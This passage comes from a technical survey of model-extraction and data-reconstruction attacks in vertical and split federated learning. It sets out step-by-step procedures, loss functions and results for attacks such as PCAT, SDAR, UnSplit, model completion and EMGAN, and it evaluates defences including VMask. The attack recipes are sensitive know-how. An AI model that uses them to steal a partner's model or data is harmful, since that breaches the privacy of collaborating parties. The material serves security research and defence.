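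Without pairs, the bank can still use its own top model, which was trained together with the retailer's bottom model. The top model predicts correctly only if the embeddings encode information the way they did during training. The bank can therefore attach a new bottom model to the top model, feed in auxiliary samples with known labels, and adjust the new bottom model until the predictions are right.

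Gao and Zhang built their pseudo-client attack, PCAT, on this idea. In the simpler version, the attacker waits until joint training has ended, then freezes the top model, attaches a surrogate with random weights, and trains only the surrogate. It never uses the other party's embeddings.

In the full version the attacker trains the surrogate during joint training. In each round it does the following:

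1. It receives a batch of embeddings from the passive party, as usual.
2. It picks auxiliary samples with the same labels as the samples in that batch, and turns them into embeddings with its surrogate.
3. It runs both sets of embeddings through the current top model and computes a separate loss for each.
4. It uses the auxiliary loss to update the surrogate.
5. It uses the genuine loss to update the top model and to compute the gradient it sends to the passive party.

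With one passive party, the loss for the surrogate in round $t$ is

$$\tilde L_t = \ell\big(g(\hat f_B(x'; \hat\theta_B);\, \varphi_t),\; y'\big), \qquad \hat\theta_B \leftarrow \hat\theta_B - \eta\, \frac{\partial \tilde L_t}{\partial \hat\theta_B},$$

where $(x', y')$ is an auxiliary sample with its label, $\varphi_t$ are the top model's current parameters, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. The derivative passes through the top model, but this update leaves $\varphi_t$ unchanged.

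Unlike PISTE's least squares and the losses used to copy whole prediction services, this loss contains no output of the victim model. Joint training has shaped the values of $\varphi_t$, and the surrogate learns about the retailer's model only through these values. The passive party receives exactly the gradients it would have received without an attack, so it has nothing to detect.

Gao and Zhang found that training the surrogate alongside the victim works better than waiting until the victim is finished. They first tested this on a complete digit classifier, with an attacker that had only 100 images and could copy the victim's output probabilities. Copying the finished classifier gave 82.06% accuracy, and following it through training gave 88.44%. An independent model trained on the same 100 images reached 73.52%, and the victim reached 98.82%. They attribute the improvement to the sequence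 of earlier targets, which guides the copy towards the final one more precisely. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly explains that, in PCAT, tracking the client's learning keeps the surrogate away from solutions whose internal features don't match the victim's.

Two adjustments make the copied model more accurate. Choosing auxiliary samples with matching labels reduced its accuracy gap with the victim from 9.06 to 6.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10, with 100 images per class. Skipping the first batches, when the top model is still close to random, raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one image per class.

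### How well PCAT works

Gao and Zhang tested PCAT on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. One client held the complete images and ran the network's first two blocks of layers. It gave the labels to the server, which ran the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent on the test images. "Own data only" is a complete model that the attacker trained on its auxiliary images without any attack.

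| Dataset and network | Attacker's images | Own data only | Surrogate trained afterwards | Surrogate trained alongside | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 50 | 63.38 | 91.67 | 96.89 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 2,500 | 74.16 | 85.62 | 89.48 | 93.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNet | 2,000 | 13.62 | 69.80 | 73.46 | about 80 |

The attacker's sets were 0.1%, 5.6% and 2.2% as large as the client's training sets. The benefit of the attack is the improvement over "own data only". On CIFAR-10, the attacker could reach 74% without the attack, so PCAT added about 15 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, it added almost 60 percentage points.

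The gain may be this large partly because the server already held most of the network. The client held only the first two blocks of MobileNet. Early layers of image networks tend to detect simple patterns such as edges, which a surrogate can learn from few images. The copy became less accurate when the client ran more of the network. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy was 79.01% when the client ran one block, 78.23% with two, 75.33% with three and 68.63% with four.

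The amount of auxiliary data also mattered, especially on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.03% with 100 auxiliary images and 89.42% with 2,500. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 45.40% with one image per class to 77.11% with 25.

In these tests the attacker drew its images from the client's own training set, which a real active party could seldom do. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, object that PCAT depends too heavily on such private samples. Most of the experiments do rely on them, but the method doesn't require them. Gao and Zhang also ran tests with images from a separate part of the same benchmarks. With 100 such images on MNIST, the surrogate pipeline reached 98.01% accuracy, against the victim's 99.00%. With 200 on CIFAR-10, it reached 82.77% against 93.20%, although the client ran only the first block in that test. Accuracy fell further when some or all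 of the images came from ImageNet instead.

The top model lets the attacker classify images from classes missing from its own data. When the attacker had no images of the digit 3, an independent model couldn't recognise a 3 at all, but the PCAT pipeline classified 94.95% of them correctly. When the attacker had no images of deer from CIFAR-10, the pipeline recognised 70.2% of the deer. The surrogate learns from the other classes how to turn an image into a suitable embedding, and the top model can already identify embeddings that belong to the missing class.

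The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, but its surrogate must be large enough. On MNIST, a surrogate with the same layers as the client's model reached 97.17%, a larger one 97.13%, and one that was too simple 73.60%. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, where a simpler surrogate reached 87.54%, one with the same structure 88.90%, and one built from a different kind of block 84.96%.

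All these figures are stealing accuracies, and the surrogate's agreement with the victim model may be lower, because PCAT trains the surrogate to predict the true labels even where the victim model gets them wrong.

### Matching the embeddings as a whole

A surrogate can give correct predictions with embeddings very different from the victim's. Suppose the retailer's bottom model is a single weight of 0.5, and the top model predicts default whenever the embedding is positive. A surrogate with a weight of 5 gives the same predictions for everyone, but its embeddings are ten times as large as the retailer's. If the auxiliary samples are few and easy to separate, the training loss may keep falling as the weight grows past 0.5.

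Zhu and colleagues observed such a mismatch on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a standard image network, split at its seventh level. They trained a surrogate through the frozen top model, much as PCAT does. Its loss on the auxiliary images fell to about the genuine model's loss on the private images. They also trained a decoder network to turn embeddings back into images. It worked well on the surrogate's embeddings but failed on the client's. They concluded that the surrogate had overfitted the auxiliary data and learned different internal representations.

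Their attack, SDAR, corrects this with the embeddings that the active party receives anyway. The attacker doesn't know which inputs produced them, so it can't match them one by one. It can still make the surrogate's embeddings look like the genuine ones as a group. To do so it trains a third network, a discriminator $d$, which receives an embedding and estimates the probability that it's genuine. In each round the attacker

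1. completes the normal training step with the passive party,
2. computes surrogate embeddings $\hat h = \hat f_B(x')$ for a batch of auxiliary samples,
3. trains the discriminator to tell $\hat h$ from the genuine embeddings $h_B$,
4. trains the surrogate both to produce correct predictions and to fool the discriminator, and
5. trains a decoder to recover the auxiliary samples from $\hat h$.

For one embedding of each kind, the losses in steps 3 and 4 are

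$$L_d = -\ln\big(1 - d(\hat h)\big) - \ln d(h_B),$$

$$L_{\hat f} = \ell\big(g(\hat h),\, y'\big) - \lambda \ln d(\hat h),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second goal. If the discriminator gives a surrogate embedding a 20% chance of being genuine, the penalty $-\ln d(\hat h)$ is 1.61. If it can't tell the two kinds apart and answers 50%, the penalty is 0.69. The surrogate can lower the penalty by producing embeddings with the same sizes and patterns as the real ones.

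Neither goal is enough by itself. In the single-weight example, suppose the feature values are distributed symmetrically around zero. A surrogate with a weight of −0.5 would produce the same distribution of embeddings as the retailer's model, so the discriminator couldn't distinguish the two, yet every prediction would be wrong. The label loss rules out this surrogate but allows the weight of 5, which the discriminator rules out.

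Zhu and colleagues assume that the auxiliary samples follow a similar distribution to the private ones but include none of them, which is a stricter condition than in most of PCAT's tests. They first let the attacker know the client's architecture, then give it only the input and output sizes. They report that SDAR remains effective even then, and also with limited auxiliary data.

SDAR is mainly designed to reconstruct data, so its main results don't directly measure the quality of the stolen model. With the network split at level 7, it reconstructed private CIFAR-10 images with a mean squared error below 0.025, while earlier passive attacks produced nothing useful. The decoder learned only from the surrogate's embeddings and from another discriminator that scored its output. Its success on the client's embeddings is therefore good indirect evidence that the surrogate had learned similar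 representations. However, SDAR's reconstruction errors aren't comparable with PISTE's agreement or PCAT's accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that earlier work, including PCAT, attacked client models that were too shallow and too wide for their inputs. A wider model produces embeddings with more numbers, which retain more of the input. In their experiments, inference attacks became harder when the client ran more layers or used narrower ones. PCAT's accuracy fell from 79% to 69% as the client's part of the model grew, which is consistent with the effect of depth, though Gao and Zhang used different networks and measured accuracy instead of reconstruction.

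*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* presents FORA, which, like SDAR, copies the client's model in order to recover the client's data. The server trains a substitute for the client's model on auxiliary data, and aligns the substitute's embeddings with the distribution of those it receives from the client. It then trains a network to reconstruct the auxiliary samples from the substitute's embeddings, and applies that network to the client's embeddings. Xu and colleagues say that PCAT relies on private training samples, and they designed FORA to avoid this. They tested it in a range of settings, including with auxiliary data unlike the client's.

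An active party that wants only the model could stop before training the reconstruction network. It would still have to check the substitute's predictions, because embeddings good enough to reconstruct an image may not be good enough for a top model to classify it, and vice versa.

### Guessing the inputs as well as the weights

UnSplit, which Erdogan, Küpçü and Çiçek introduced in 2021, needs no auxiliary data at all. The active party receives an embedding $h_B$ and tries to find both the input and the bottom model that produced it. In its basic form the problem is

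$$\min_{\hat x,\, \hat\theta_B} \left\| \hat f_B(\hat x;\, \hat\theta_B) - h_B \right\|_2^2 .$$

UnSplit uses coordinate gradient descent to estimate both the input and the weights. The attacker alternates between improving its guess of the input with the weights held fixed and improving its guess of the weights with the input held fixed.

The attack is difficult because many combinations of weights and features produce the same embedding. An embedding of 1 could come from a weight of 0.5 and a feature of 2, or from a weight of 0.25 and a feature of 4. Seeing more embeddings doesn't help the attacker tell these apart in this example, because doubling all the features and halving the weight leaves every embedding unchanged. UnSplit therefore assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, which limits the functions the attacker has to consider. The search still becomes much harder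 with more layers.

Gao and Zhang compared UnSplit with PCAT when the client ran one or two blocks of layers. In this test PCAT used 50 images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, all from the client's training set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | MNIST, UnSplit | MNIST, PCAT | CIFAR-10, UnSplit | CIFAR-10, PCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 98.00 | 99.00 | 71.00 | 93.20 |
| Copy of one block | 93.75 | 98.75 | 43.69 | 91.10 |
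| Copy of two blocks | 63.30 | 96.79 | 22.12 | 78.57 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so UnSplit's copy of two blocks was only slightly useful. However, the comparison favours PCAT, because its attacker had labelled images from the private training set and UnSplit's had none. The CIFAR-10 victim models also differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy. The results show how much a small auxiliary set can help, and that UnSplit degrades quickly as the client's part grows. PCAT can't run without auxiliary data, so the results don't compare the two methods for an attacker who has none.

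PCAT can also need less computation than UnSplit. Gao and Zhang's formulas give about 44 billion arithmetic operations for PCAT and 407 billion for UnSplit in their MNIST example with 50 auxiliary images. PCAT makes 2,000 passes instead of 20, but only over its own 50 images, while UnSplit processes the embeddings of all 54,000 private ones.

### What each attack needs

The table sets out the usual assumptions of each attack when the active party has the labels.

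| Attack | Data the attacker needs | Knows the victim's architecture | Uses the victim's embeddings | When it copies the model | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISTE | Features of samples that the victim processes | No | Yes, paired with their inputs | After training | Copy the model, then reconstruct data |
| UnSplit | None | Yes | Yes, without inputs | After training | Copy the model and reconstruct data |
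| PCAT | Labelled samples for the same task | No | No | During training, or less accurately afterwards | Copy the model, then reconstruct data |
| SDAR | Labelled samples from a similar distribution | Not necessarily | Yes, without inputs | During training | Reconstruct data |
| FORA | Auxiliary samples, none of them private | No | Yes, without inputs | During training | Reconstruct data |

Carrying PCAT and SDAR over to VFL between companies requires more data than the table suggests. In PCAT's experiments, one client's embedding was the top model's only input. The bank's top model also needs an embedding of the customer's credit features, so the loss for a surrogate of the retailer's model becomes

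$$\ell\big(g(f_A(x'_A),\, \hat f_B(x'_B)),\; y'\big).$$

Each auxiliary sample must therefore contain one person's credit features, shopping features and repayment outcome. The bank could use customers who don't shop at this retailer if it could buy records of their purchases elsewhere. If a third company were in the system, the bank would also need that company's features for the same people and a surrogate for the company's bottom model. The attacker in *URVFL* has complete rows like these. Zhu and colleagues state that SDAR extends to several clients without modification, because each exchanges the same information with the server as a single client would. The messages are the same, but when each client holds different features, the attacker still has to fill in the top model's other inputs.

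A surrogate can also learn less from the top model when the top model relies less on the retailer. If credit history alone predicts default well, the trained top model may barely use $h_B$. The gradient that reaches the surrogate is then small, and very different surrogates produce almost the same predictions. If the top model ignored $h_B$, even a surrogate with random weights would reach 100% agreement. Evaluators can detect this problem by replacing the retailer's bottom model with an untrained one and measuring how far the pipeline's accuracy falls.

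## How can a party without labels copy the label holder's model?

The retailer may in turn want the bank's model for predicting defaults. It can get a few labels elsewhere and train its own replacement for the top model, or it can try to learn about the top model from the gradients it receives during training.

### Completing a trained bottom model

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the first method, model completion, in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*. The retailer follows the protocol until training ends, and then

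1. adds a small classifier $\hat g$ with random weights on top of its bottom model,
2. obtains the true outcomes for a few dozen of its customers, and
3. trains the classifier and the bottom model together on these customers and on the others, whose outcomes it doesn't know.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy the labels from its own employees. For the customers without labels, the attacker uses semi-supervised learning, in which the model's own guesses serve as provisional labels. The finished model predicts

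$$\tilde y = \arg\max\, \hat g\big(f_B(x_B)\big).$$

The bank's top model also takes the credit embedding $h_A$, which the retailer's completed model lacks. The completed model therefore gives the same prediction for two customers with identical purchases but different credit histories, even though the bank can tell them apart. The retailer gets a substitute for the bank's predictions but only a partial copy of $g$. Fu and colleagues wanted to infer labels, so they measured accuracy on the true labels rather than agreement with the bank's model.

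In the main experiments, two parties each held part of every sample, such as one half of a photograph. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for BHI, a set of breast tissue images, where it gives F1 scores, which suit unbalanced classes better. On CIFAR-100, a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the five most probable.

| Dataset | Classes | Attacker's labels | Joint model, test samples | Completed model, training samples | Completed model, test samples |
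|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40 | 82.80 | 80.24 | 62.99 |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 40 | 73.69 | 72.06 | 54.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 400 | 75.11 | 62.67 | 43.19 |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 10 | 100 | 71.67 | 63.35 | 63.70 |
| Criteo (advert clicks) | 2 | 100 | 71.32 | 68.28 | 67.85 |
| BHI | 2 | 70 | 83.40 | 76.14 | 75.19 |

The last column is the relevant one for someone who wants a working model. On the photographs, the attack did much better on the samples used in joint training, probably because the bottom model had partly memorised their labels through the gradients. Better results on those samples help an attacker who wants to know which past customers defaulted, but not one who wants to score new customers.

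The attack works mostly because the bottom model is already trained. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 62.99% accuracy on test images, compared with only 16.83% for the same procedure with a randomly initialised bottom model. With ten labels, one per class, the figures were 52.35% and 11.38%. The random baseline is rather weak, because it left out the image augmentation that such training normally uses, and a real attacker could start from a public pre-trained network instead of random weights. Even so, the other party's model had clearly learned a great deal about the task from the bank's gradients.

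The attacker's share of the features limits what it can achieve. On Criteo, an attacker with 12.5% of the features could hardly infer any labels, while one with more than 35% inferred labels correctly over 65% of the time.

A dishonest passive party can increase its influence during training. In Fu and colleagues' active version, the attacker enlarges the updates to its own bottom model so that the top model comes to rely on it more. For each parameter it compares the current update $v_t$ with the previous one and computes the factor

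$$r = 1 + \gamma\, \frac{v_t}{v_{t-1}},$$

which it keeps between a minimum and a maximum, and then uses $r\,v_{t-1}$ as the new update. With $\gamma = 1$, two equal updates in a row double the step, and a change of direction shrinks it. This raised test accuracy on CINIC-10 from 54.40% to 59.95%. On CIFAR-10 it added less than half a point and cost the joint model 1.4 points. With more parties, each has less influence. On BHI, the active attack kept an F1 score above 70 with up to eight participants, but fell to about 60 with ten.

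In systems without a trained top model, the attacker can work out the labels from the gradients it receives. Suppose the bank adds up the parties' scores for each class and applies softmax. The gradient it returns for class $k$ is then $p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y$ is the true class. If the predicted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the second class is the true one, the retailer receives 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1, and the only negative number identifies the true class. Fu and colleagues recovered every training label this way on all six datasets. The retailer can then use these labels for model completion.

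### How much of the work the top model does

Model completion relies on the trained bottom model already separating the classes fairly well. Liu and colleagues found evidence that the top model does most of the mapping to labels. They argue that the bottom model separates the classes well only when the labels match natural groups in the features. For example, photographs of cats look alike, so a network that only extracts visual features will tend to group them together.

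To test this, they kept the images and regrouped the labels. In one task, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as cats and dogs as "pets". In another, the joint model classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The joint models remained about as accurate as before, but the reported accuracy of model completion on the digits fell from 93.90% to 18.66%.

This apparent collapse comes mostly from how the accuracy is scaled. Liu and colleagues divide the attack's accuracy by the accuracy of random guessing on the new task, then multiply by the accuracy of random guessing on the original one. For odd and even digits, the factor is 10/50, so even a perfect attack would score only 20%. The reported 18.66% corresponds to 93.3% correct answers. On the five CIFAR-10 pairs, the reported 23.52% corresponds to 47.0% correct answers, where guessing would get 20%. The attack achieved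 34% of the possible improvement over guessing on these pairs, compared with only 22% on the original ten classes. These two results therefore don't show that model completion fails when the labels are regrouped.

Their second experiment gives better evidence and doesn't use the rescaling. They kept the total number of layers fixed and moved the split towards the input, so the passive party had fewer layers and the active party had more. The table shows the percentage accuracy of model completion with the split at the network's second-to-last layer, and one, two and three layers earlier.

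| Dataset | Second-to-last | One earlier | Two earlier | Three earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.46 | 96.19 | 95.18 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.22 | 40.64 | 33.64 | 29.20 |
| CINIC-10 | 52.75 | 41.23 | 30.76 | 26.48 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.94 | 81.04 | 73.53 | 64.53 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.82 | 78.49 | 75.39 | 64.65 |

The joint model's accuracy changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points between the first and last columns. An attacker with fewer trained layers has to learn more of the task from its few labels, and on four of the five datasets it did considerably worse. Model completion reached 64.65% accuracy on 43 kinds of traffic sign, which is far above chance, so Liu and colleagues' description of the attacks as nearly reduced to random guessing better fits another attack they tested, which groups embeddings into clusters.

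Moving the split protects the bank's model from the retailer with little loss of accuracy, but it can expose the retailer's data and model to the bank. Liu and colleagues warn that embeddings from a shorter bottom model retain more of the raw features, which makes private data easier to infer. The PCAT experiments showed that a shorter bottom model is also easier to copy.

### What gradients reveal

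Model completion uses the gradients only indirectly, through the bottom model trained with them. Attacks that query the gradients directly come from split federated learning, where, unlike in VFL, every client holds whole samples and their labels. Each client runs a copy of the same lower layers, and a server regularly averages these copies and runs the upper layers. A client sends the server an embedding and a label, and the server returns a gradient but no prediction. The attacking client tries to copy the server's layers, which correspond to the top model in VFL.

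Hiding the predictions may achieve very little. Suppose the server's model is a logistic regression on a single number $h$, with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(wh + \beta)})$. For the usual cross-entropy loss $\ell$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,w.$$

The client submits the same $h$ twice, first with the label 0 and then with the label 1. If it receives the gradients 1.4 and −0.6, their difference is $w = 2$, and dividing 1.4 by 2 gives the hidden prediction, $p = 0.7$. Since the client knows $h$, it can also solve for $\beta$ and so recover the whole model from two gradients.

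A retailer in VFL can't choose labels, because the bank supplies them and computes only one gradient per customer. That gradient also depends on the credit embedding, which the retailer never sees. Attacks that need to choose labels therefore don't work in VFL without changes.

Deeper models are harder to recover. According to Li and colleagues, gradients alone determine the weights of a two-layer ReLU network only up to their signs, which the attacker needs predictions to find. They therefore train randomly initialized surrogates of the server's layers, assuming the attacker knows the architecture of those layers. Their five attacks differ in the data they require.

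A client with no real data can generate inputs to train the surrogate on. In Craft-ME, the client starts from random noise and picks a class. It requests the gradient from the server, changes the noise in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this 20 or 50 times. The result doesn't look like a real image, but the server's model assigns it to the chosen class. The client collects many such inputs and trains the surrogate on them. GAN-ME instead uses the gradients to train a generator network, which can produce any number of inputs for each class.

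**Related images.** GM-ME, the gradient-matching attack, needs images from a similar collection, such as CIFAR-100 for a victim trained on CIFAR-10. Let $f$ be the client's layers, $g$ the server's and $\hat g$ the surrogate. The client trains $\hat g$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{GM}} = \left\| \nabla_x\, \ell\big(\hat g(f(x)), y\big) - \nabla_x\, \ell\big(g(f(x)), y\big) \right\|_2^2 .$$

The server returns the gradient for the embedding, and the client backpropagates it through its own layers to get the gradient for the image $x$. The client queries each image with several different labels $y$, much as in the logistic example. Training is slow because the client has to differentiate a gradient. In one test, GM-ME took 5,554 seconds in total, while Train-ME, described next, took 318.

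A client that has some of the training data, with labels, can use Train-ME, which attaches new upper layers to the client's lower layers and trains them on those labelled images. This is essentially model completion and makes no gradient queries. SoftTrain-ME also queries the gradient for each image with every possible label. If a wrong label's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the true label's, the client gives that wrong label a higher probability in the surrogate's training target.

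### More layers on the server

Li and colleagues tested the attacks on VGG-11, an 11-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 to 91.89% accuracy. In the fine-tuning setting, the server started from a trained model that barely changed, so the same query kept returning the same gradient. In the other setting, the clients and the server trained the network from scratch. The attackers that used training data had 1,000 images in the fine-tuning setting and 5,000 in the from-scratch setting. The table gives the copy's accuracy in percent when the server runs two, five or eight layers.

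| Attack | Fine-tuning, 2 | 5 | 8 | From scratch, 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91.64 | 83.46 | 35.48 | 85.99 | 35.58 | 15.34 |
| GAN-ME | 91.86 | 84.93 | 18.82 | 85.99 | 40.03 | 17.49 |
| GM-ME | 92.02 | 80.28 | 12.45 | 53.06 | 12.13 | 10.88 |
| Train-ME | 92.05 | 90.82 | 70.28 | 90.58 | 89.86 | 78.64 |
| SoftTrain-ME | 91.99 | 90.48 | 71.32 | 90.31 | 87.02 | 56.78 |
| Own images only | 49.64 | 49.64 | 49.64 | 72.63 | 72.63 | 72.63 |

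With two layers on the server and a stable model, every attack produced a nearly perfect copy. GM-ME's copy was the most faithful, agreeing with the victim on 99.87% of test images. With eight layers on the server, the three attacks without training data produced worse models than the client could have trained on 1,000 images of its own.

Train-ME was the best or nearly the best attack in almost every column, although it doesn't use the server's gradients. When the server ran five layers, the client already had the other six fully trained, and 1,000 images were enough to train replacements for the missing five. Having those six layers added 41 percentage points to the result from the images alone. With eight layers on the server and training from scratch, the benefit was only 6 points. A server can't stop Train-ME by restricting or altering gradient queries, because the attack makes none.

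The gradient attacks are also sensitive to the number of queries and the surrogate's architecture. The fine-tuning results came from 100,000 queries. With 10,000 queries and five layers on the server, GM-ME's accuracy fell from 80.28% to 65.77%, and it dropped below 20% when the surrogate's architecture differed even slightly from the victim's. Train-ME stayed above 90% with every architecture tested.

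When the network is trained from scratch, the server's weights keep changing, so gradients collected at different times come from different versions of its model. The attacks also interfere with the joint training. Clients that sent noise or false labels lowered the victim's accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, which the server might notice.

A server can't simply keep almost all the layers, because that would make the clients' data less safe. Li and colleagues found that the server could reconstruct the clients' images more accurately when the clients' part of the network was shorter. VFL has the same conflict.

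### Extraction with 50 images, or none

The changing gradients were a smaller obstacle than these results suggested. *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) improved the attack for training from scratch with three changes.

The attacker starts training its surrogate in the first round of joint training instead of waiting until the end. The server's model keeps changing during this time, so the generator's images change too, and the surrogate learns from a wider variety of them. In one test, a surrogate trained with changing gradients learned more slowly than one trained with stable gradients, but ended up more accurate. PCAT, in which the server copies the client's model, also benefits from training alongside the victim.

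The attacker also uses ten generators in turn, because a single one tends to produce almost identical images for each class. Finally, it mixes generated and real images according to

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \text{clip}\big(x_{\text{gen}} + \alpha\, x_{\text{real}},\, -1,\, 1\big),$$

where $\alpha$ varies between 0.4 and 0.6 and clipping keeps every pixel within the permitted range. It sends the mixtures to the server and uses the returned gradients to adjust the generators, until the victim model classifies the mixtures confidently. An attacker without real images mixes generated ones with each other.

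The experiments again used VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The server held five layers, and one of the five clients was the attacker. With 50 training images, 0.1% of the total, EMGAN reached 83.65% accuracy, compared with 71.71% for Train-ME and about 90% for the victim. Without any real images, EMGAN reached 81.25%, compared with 45.45% for GAN-ME. Most of that improvement came from early training, which alone raised accuracy to 74.06%.

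Real images soon make the additional machinery less useful. With 200 of them, EMGAN reached 85.85% and Train-ME 83.35%.

An attacker can sometimes do better without real data. When each client had images from only two of the ten classes, the copy made by the attacker with 50 images classified 19.49% of test images correctly, about what a model that recognises only two classes can achieve. The attacker without data reached 65.47%, slightly above the victim model's 63.25%, because it could generate inputs for all ten classes. This result again depends on the client being able to attach any label to any input, which a passive party in VFL can't do.

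EMGAN also becomes weaker when the server runs more layers or the task has more classes. Li and colleagues chose the five-layer setting by assuming that the system's owner gives the clients as few layers as possible while keeping reconstructed images sufficiently blurred. For this network and dataset, that meant six layers for the clients and five for the server.

### Defences and what they cost

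In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed L1 regularisation for split federated learning. It adds a penalty to the training loss equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the clients' layers. This pushes many weights towards zero, so the layers that every client receives extract less useful information. The table shows, in percent, its effect on Train-ME with 1,000 images and five layers on the server.

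| $\lambda$ | Joint model's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.71 | 90.23 | 94.73 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43 | 87.45 | 91.10 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37 | 82.18 | 86.01 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00 | 76.45 | 80.78 |

The strongest penalty lowered the copy's accuracy by 13.8 points and the joint model's by 6.7, so about half of the apparent protection came from making the joint model worse. With four layers on the server, the same penalty lowered the joint model's accuracy by 8.5 points, and the copy was still only 2.4 points less accurate than the joint model.

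In the EMGAN paper, Li and colleagues call this drop in accuracy significant and suggest withholding gradients instead. An attacker with few or artificial samples usually has a much lower training loss than honest clients, so the server sends gradients only to clients whose loss is above a threshold. This reduced EMGAN's accuracy to 38% when the attacker had no real images, but only to 75% when it had some. They say the defense doesn't affect honest clients, but they give no figure for the joint model. The defense stops working when honest clients also have little data, because their losses then look like the attacker's.

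Model completion in VFL has proved hard to prevent. Fu and colleagues tried four defences in 2022, including adding noise to the gradients, compressing them and rounding them to a few values. Some helped against the attack that reads labels from the signs of gradients, but none was effective against model completion.

In *VMask*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested three of these methods and tested a defence of their own. They compared each attack with one that starts from an untrained bottom model, since no defence can stop the attacker learning from its own features and labels. The table shows averages over three image datasets for ResNet-18 bottom models, in percentage points.

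| Defence | Change in joint model's accuracy | Attack's advantage over an untrained bottom model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.4 |
| Noise | −3.9 | 36.6 |
| Compression | −2.0 | 38.4 |
| Rounding | −6.2 | 30.3 |
| VMask | −0.3 | 3.4 |

Stronger interference can make the joint model useless before it protects the labels. Tan and colleagues also tested a penalty on the correlation between the embeddings and the private labels. On a news classification task, the penalty reduced the joint model's accuracy to 25.26%, below the 33.43% that the active party could reach alone.

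VMask prevents the retailer from holding its complete bottom model, so the retailer has no complete model to attach a classifier to. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts. Modulo 100, for example, a weight of 5 can be split into 37 and 68, and neither part alone reveals the 5. The retailer and the bank each hold one part of every weight in certain layers and compute those layers together. This gives the same result as using the real weights, so the joint model loses almost no accuracy.

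In VMask, the bank decides which layers to hide by training a surrogate of the retailer's bottom model with the method from PCAT. After every round of training, the bank attacks this surrogate with model completion and hides more layers until the attack's accuracy falls below a limit the bank has set. The bank needs auxiliary data amounting to 1 to 5% of the retailer's dataset, as well as the architecture of the retailer's model. A retailer that considers its bottom model valuable may refuse to use VMask, because doing so lets the bank build the kind of copy described in the previous section.

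VMask's protection was weaker for text. With DistilBERT, a language model of 67 million parameters, the joint model lost only 0.09 points, but the attack still had an average advantage of 8.1 points over an untrained bottom model. Training DistilBERT with VMask took 1.8 times as long as usual. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one round took 319 seconds instead of about 14, although Tan and colleagues describe the extra running time as marginal.

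The security argument also holds only if the weights change before the retailer has seen enough examples to recover them. The retailer sees the numbers that enter and leave a hidden layer. If the layer takes $n$ numbers as input, $n$ suitable examples are enough to solve for its weights. Tan and colleagues therefore keep each batch smaller than $n$ and rely on the weights changing before the next batch arrives. The weights stop changing after training, so a retailer that still sees these numbers could collect enough suitable examples over many predictions to recover the layer.

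## How similar must the auxiliary data be to the victim's data?

Suppose the retailer's bottom model turns two features of a customer, $a$ and $b$, into the number $2a - b$. The bank knows the features of two customers, (1, 1) and (2, 2), and has received their embeddings, 1 and 2. If it fits a linear surrogate by gradient descent, starting from zero weights, it gets $0.5a + 0.5b$, which reproduces both embeddings exactly. But for a customer with features (3, 1), the surrogate returns 2 and the retailer's model returns 5.

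More customers whose two features are equal wouldn't help. From them the bank can learn only that the two weights add up to 1, and the surrogate already gives the right embeddings for (5, 5) and (10, 10). A single customer at (1, 0), whose embedding is 2, is enough to determine both weights. The first must be 2, so the second is −1, and the surrogate is now right for every input.

The point that repaired the surrogate is farther from (3, 1) than (2, 2) is. So the bank lacked coverage, meaning samples in which the two features vary separately. It already had enough samples, including ones that looked like the customer in question. The distinction between likeness, coverage and quantity also applies to real bottom models, but they are much more flexible than this one, so an attacker needs more than one extra point.

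### Two bounds

Let $p_V(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the victim's data and $p_A(x)$ its probability in the auxiliary data. Let $e(x)$ be 1 where the surrogate and the victim disagree and 0 elsewhere. If no input is more than $C$ times as likely in the victim's data as in the auxiliary data, so that $p_V(x) \le C\,p_A(x)$, then

$$\sum_x p_V(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; C \sum_x p_A(x)\,e(x).$$

The surrogate's rate of disagreement with the victim is therefore at most $C$ times as high on the victim's data as on the auxiliary data. If $C = 5$ and the two models disagree on 2% of held-out auxiliary samples, they disagree on at most 10% of the victim's data.

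Suppose the two sets of customers differ only in how many belong to each age group:

| Age | Victim's data | Auxiliary data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| 40 to 64 | 30% | 26% | 1.15 |
| 65 and over | 20% | 4% | 5 |

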